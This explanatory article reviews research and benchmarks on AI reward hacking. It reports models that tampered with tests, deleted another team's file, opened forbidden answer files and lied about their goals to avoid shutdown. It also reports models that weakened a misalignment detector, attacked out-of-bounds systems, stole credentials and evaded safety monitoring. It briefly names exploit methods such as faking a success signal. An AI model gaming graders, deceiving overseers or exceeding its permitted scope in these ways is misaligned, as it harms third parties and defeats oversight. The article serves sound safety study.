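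This is the best evidence in the study that a model can learn more than the specific behavior it was trained on. Redwood's training taught the models to tamper with test files, which the documents never mentioned. A model that had learned only to tamper would have no reason to change its list comprehensions to suit a grader. Evidence about cheating itself supports the same conclusion. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training on examples of fairly harmless cheating also made models cheat when cheating required serious harm and evading oversight.

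The document method also has weaknesses. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work from Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat can increase or reduce how much it cheats. Højmark and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving AI behaviour out of their documents and comparing two matched copies, but they can't rule out that one party's documents were more convincing than the other's. Such a difference could bias a single measurement of the gap, but it would not explain why the gap grew during training.

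The researchers had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method gave reliable results. If the method showed no gap in a new model, the belief might not have taken hold. A more capable model might even detect that someone had implanted the belief.

The main limitation is that the o3 results come from one training run and from checkpoints that had no safety training and that no customer has used. Safety training can remove nearly all the misconduct that a test measures, as the log scenario showed. The study doesn't show how much reward-seeking remained in the released o3.

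### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat could also change in ways that have little to do with graders. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) found a broad change of this kind. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on ordinary text mixed with documents about reward hacking, at a rate of 1%. The documents described exploits such as ending a program early with a signal that means success, or redefining equality so that every comparison is true. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to these exploits.

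As the model learned to cheat, its other behavior changed too. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned (to share its developers' aims). When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should hide this to avoid a shutdown, then prepared a lie about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

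Misconduct rose on all six of the team's measures at about the point where more than 2% of training episodes contained a successful hack. It didn't rise in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised hacking, and the documents alone hadn't increased it either. The rewarded cheating, not the coding tasks or the documents, therefore seems to have changed the model.

Anthropic then tried to fix the model with RLHF. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. A developer who tested it mainly through conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

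### Permission to cheat

Most surprisingly, the model that learned to reward hack despite strict warnings in its training instructions became more misaligned, while misalignment fell sharply when the instructions described reward hacking as allowed. Anthropic calls instructions that permit reward hacking in this way inoculation prompts.

The proposed explanation is that when training rewards a model for doing what it takes to be forbidden, the model may learn to see itself as one that ignores its developers' wishes, and such a model might also lie or commit sabotage. Models often recognize that developers don't want them to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that models which exploited METR's scoring code disavowed such strategies when asked. If the instructions permit the exploit, using it is no longer disobedience,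 so rewarding it is less likely to reinforce disobedience in general. On this account, strict warnings backfire because they make every rewarded hack a clear act of disobedience.

Permission does not close the loophole, so the model may still learn the exploit. Permission is meant to limit what else it learns. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop for hacks the company fails to detect. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy, and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies of this sort could leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggered it.

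### Hacker-Opus

In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 of the company's own environments, all of which they knew to be exploitable. They thought a real training run might plausibly produce a similar result if Anthropic had made no effort to prevent cheating. The model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat at a high rate.

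The researchers then placed Hacker-Opus in simulated security exercises with an answer key somewhere out of bounds. In one, they told it that it had access to the real internet but that everything outside the exercise was off limits. It described an outside company's systems as real, then attacked them. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered planting a malicious dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site seemed real and attacked it anyway. The model that Hacker-Opus started from never made an unauthorised attack in these exercises.

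Anthropic based one simulation on a real incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR judged that they apparently did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In the simulation, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved from machine to machine, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. The researchers tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents of this type, but a simulation can't establish what caused the real one.

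Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward, give advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it, and evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. But it seemed aligned when there was no obvious grader, or when misbehaving would earn no reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current task. They warn that ordinary safety tests would have shown little evidence of a problem.

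### Bad character or a concern with grades

Both of Anthropic's models learned to cheat in the company's coding environments. The 2025 model also lied about its goals and weakened a safety tool, whereas Hacker-Opus misbehaved only in pursuit of a grade. A model that learns to cheat may learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, or it may learn the separate lesson that a high score matters more than the rules.

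The contrast is less sharp than it seems. After RLHF, the 2025 model also misbehaved in programming tasks but not in conversation, and programming tasks are where a model trained this way would most expect a grader. Some of its misconduct could also have helped it get better grades, for instance because a weak misalignment detector would make future cheating harder to catch. But privately planning to hack Anthropic's servers seems unlikely to win anyone's approval, so a concern with grades doesn't explain everything the model did.

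OpenAI reports a third case, the o3 run, in which reasoning about graders became more common even though successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the part of training it examined. OpenAI also ran two of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour, and it never saw the model adopt a villainous character. So a model can come to reason more about graders without cheating often, and without the broad change that Anthropic found in 2025. In this respect, o3 looks more like Hacker-Opus.

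None of these comparisons explains why the 2025 model turned out differently. The researchers had first taught it specific exploits, through documents or, in another version of the experiment, through hints in the prompt. That may have made it clearer to the model that it was cheating. Giving the model permission worked in the 2025 study, which suggests that this difference could matter, but the experiments also differed in scale and in the models used.

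The contrastive method could help separate the explanations. If a model misbehaves to get a better grade, it should stop once it believes the grader rewards honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint mostly did. If it has learned to be a rule-breaker, that belief should change its behavior less.

The answer affects how developers should test models. A model with a generally bad character will sometimes reveal it in conversation. To expose misbehavior in a model like Hacker-Opus, a test has to include a grader the model can see and something the model can gain by misbehaving.

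### How often deployed models cheat

Two organisations now publish cheating rates for models that people can use. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. A group of models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A model counts as hacking if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

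*CheatBench* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) gives agents tasks ranging from mathematical research to office work, with chances to finish them without doing the honest work expected. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), each scenario contains bait that could lead the agent to a ready-made answer, which the instructions don't expressly forbid using. In one case, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

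The rates in the next table come from press reports. The Gray Swan rates are from Faisal and from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The September rates for CheatBench are from Infobae, and the later ones are from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

| Model family | Gray Swan, December 2026 | CheatBench, September 2026 | CheatBench, later report |
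|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 48.2% (Astra) | – |
| Claude Opus | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) | – | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
| Meta Muse Spark | – | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | – | 75% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 75% |

In September, Infobae reported that Astra's 48.2% was the lowest rate of any model tested. The later report lists two models with lower rates, perhaps because CAIS had tested newer models by then.

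Both projects find high rates for Grok and Gemini and much lower ones for Opus 5.5. Astra's rates differ so much between the projects that they can hardly measure the same thing. The projects may have tested different versions of Astra, but they also used different temptations. CheatBench measures how often a model uses an accessible answer when a task becomes difficult and nobody has expressly told it not to. Gray Swan's scenarios include other kinds of misconduct, such as damaging other people's files, that a model may be less inclined to commit.

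The mix of tasks also strongly affects the average. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks in CheatBench and on 100% of some tasks in writing reports or answering complex questions. It would have scored much better on a benchmark with more games. Small samples add uncertainty. If Gray Swan's design means about 125 runs per model, 0.8% is a single run, and only about four runs separate GPT-6.2 Astra from Opus 5.5.

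How often models cheat also depends on what the instructions say about cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 security challenges under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions against cheating, and the method of cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure.

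The UK's AI Security Institute counts only actions that go outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule. It says it uses a language model to search the transcripts for such actions, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes differences between models largely to how companies trained them, not only to how capable they are.

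These rates don't measure reward-seeking directly. An agent may copy an answer because it wants the grade, or because copying is the quickest way to do what it thinks the user asked. CAIS warns that a low score on *CheatBench* shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities planted for it. If a reward-seeker recognised the test, it would ignore those opportunities and score as well as an honest model. A developer could distinguish reward-seekers from honest models by training two versions of a deployed model, one to believe that graders reward copied answers and the other to believe that graders penalise them, then comparing how often each version copies.
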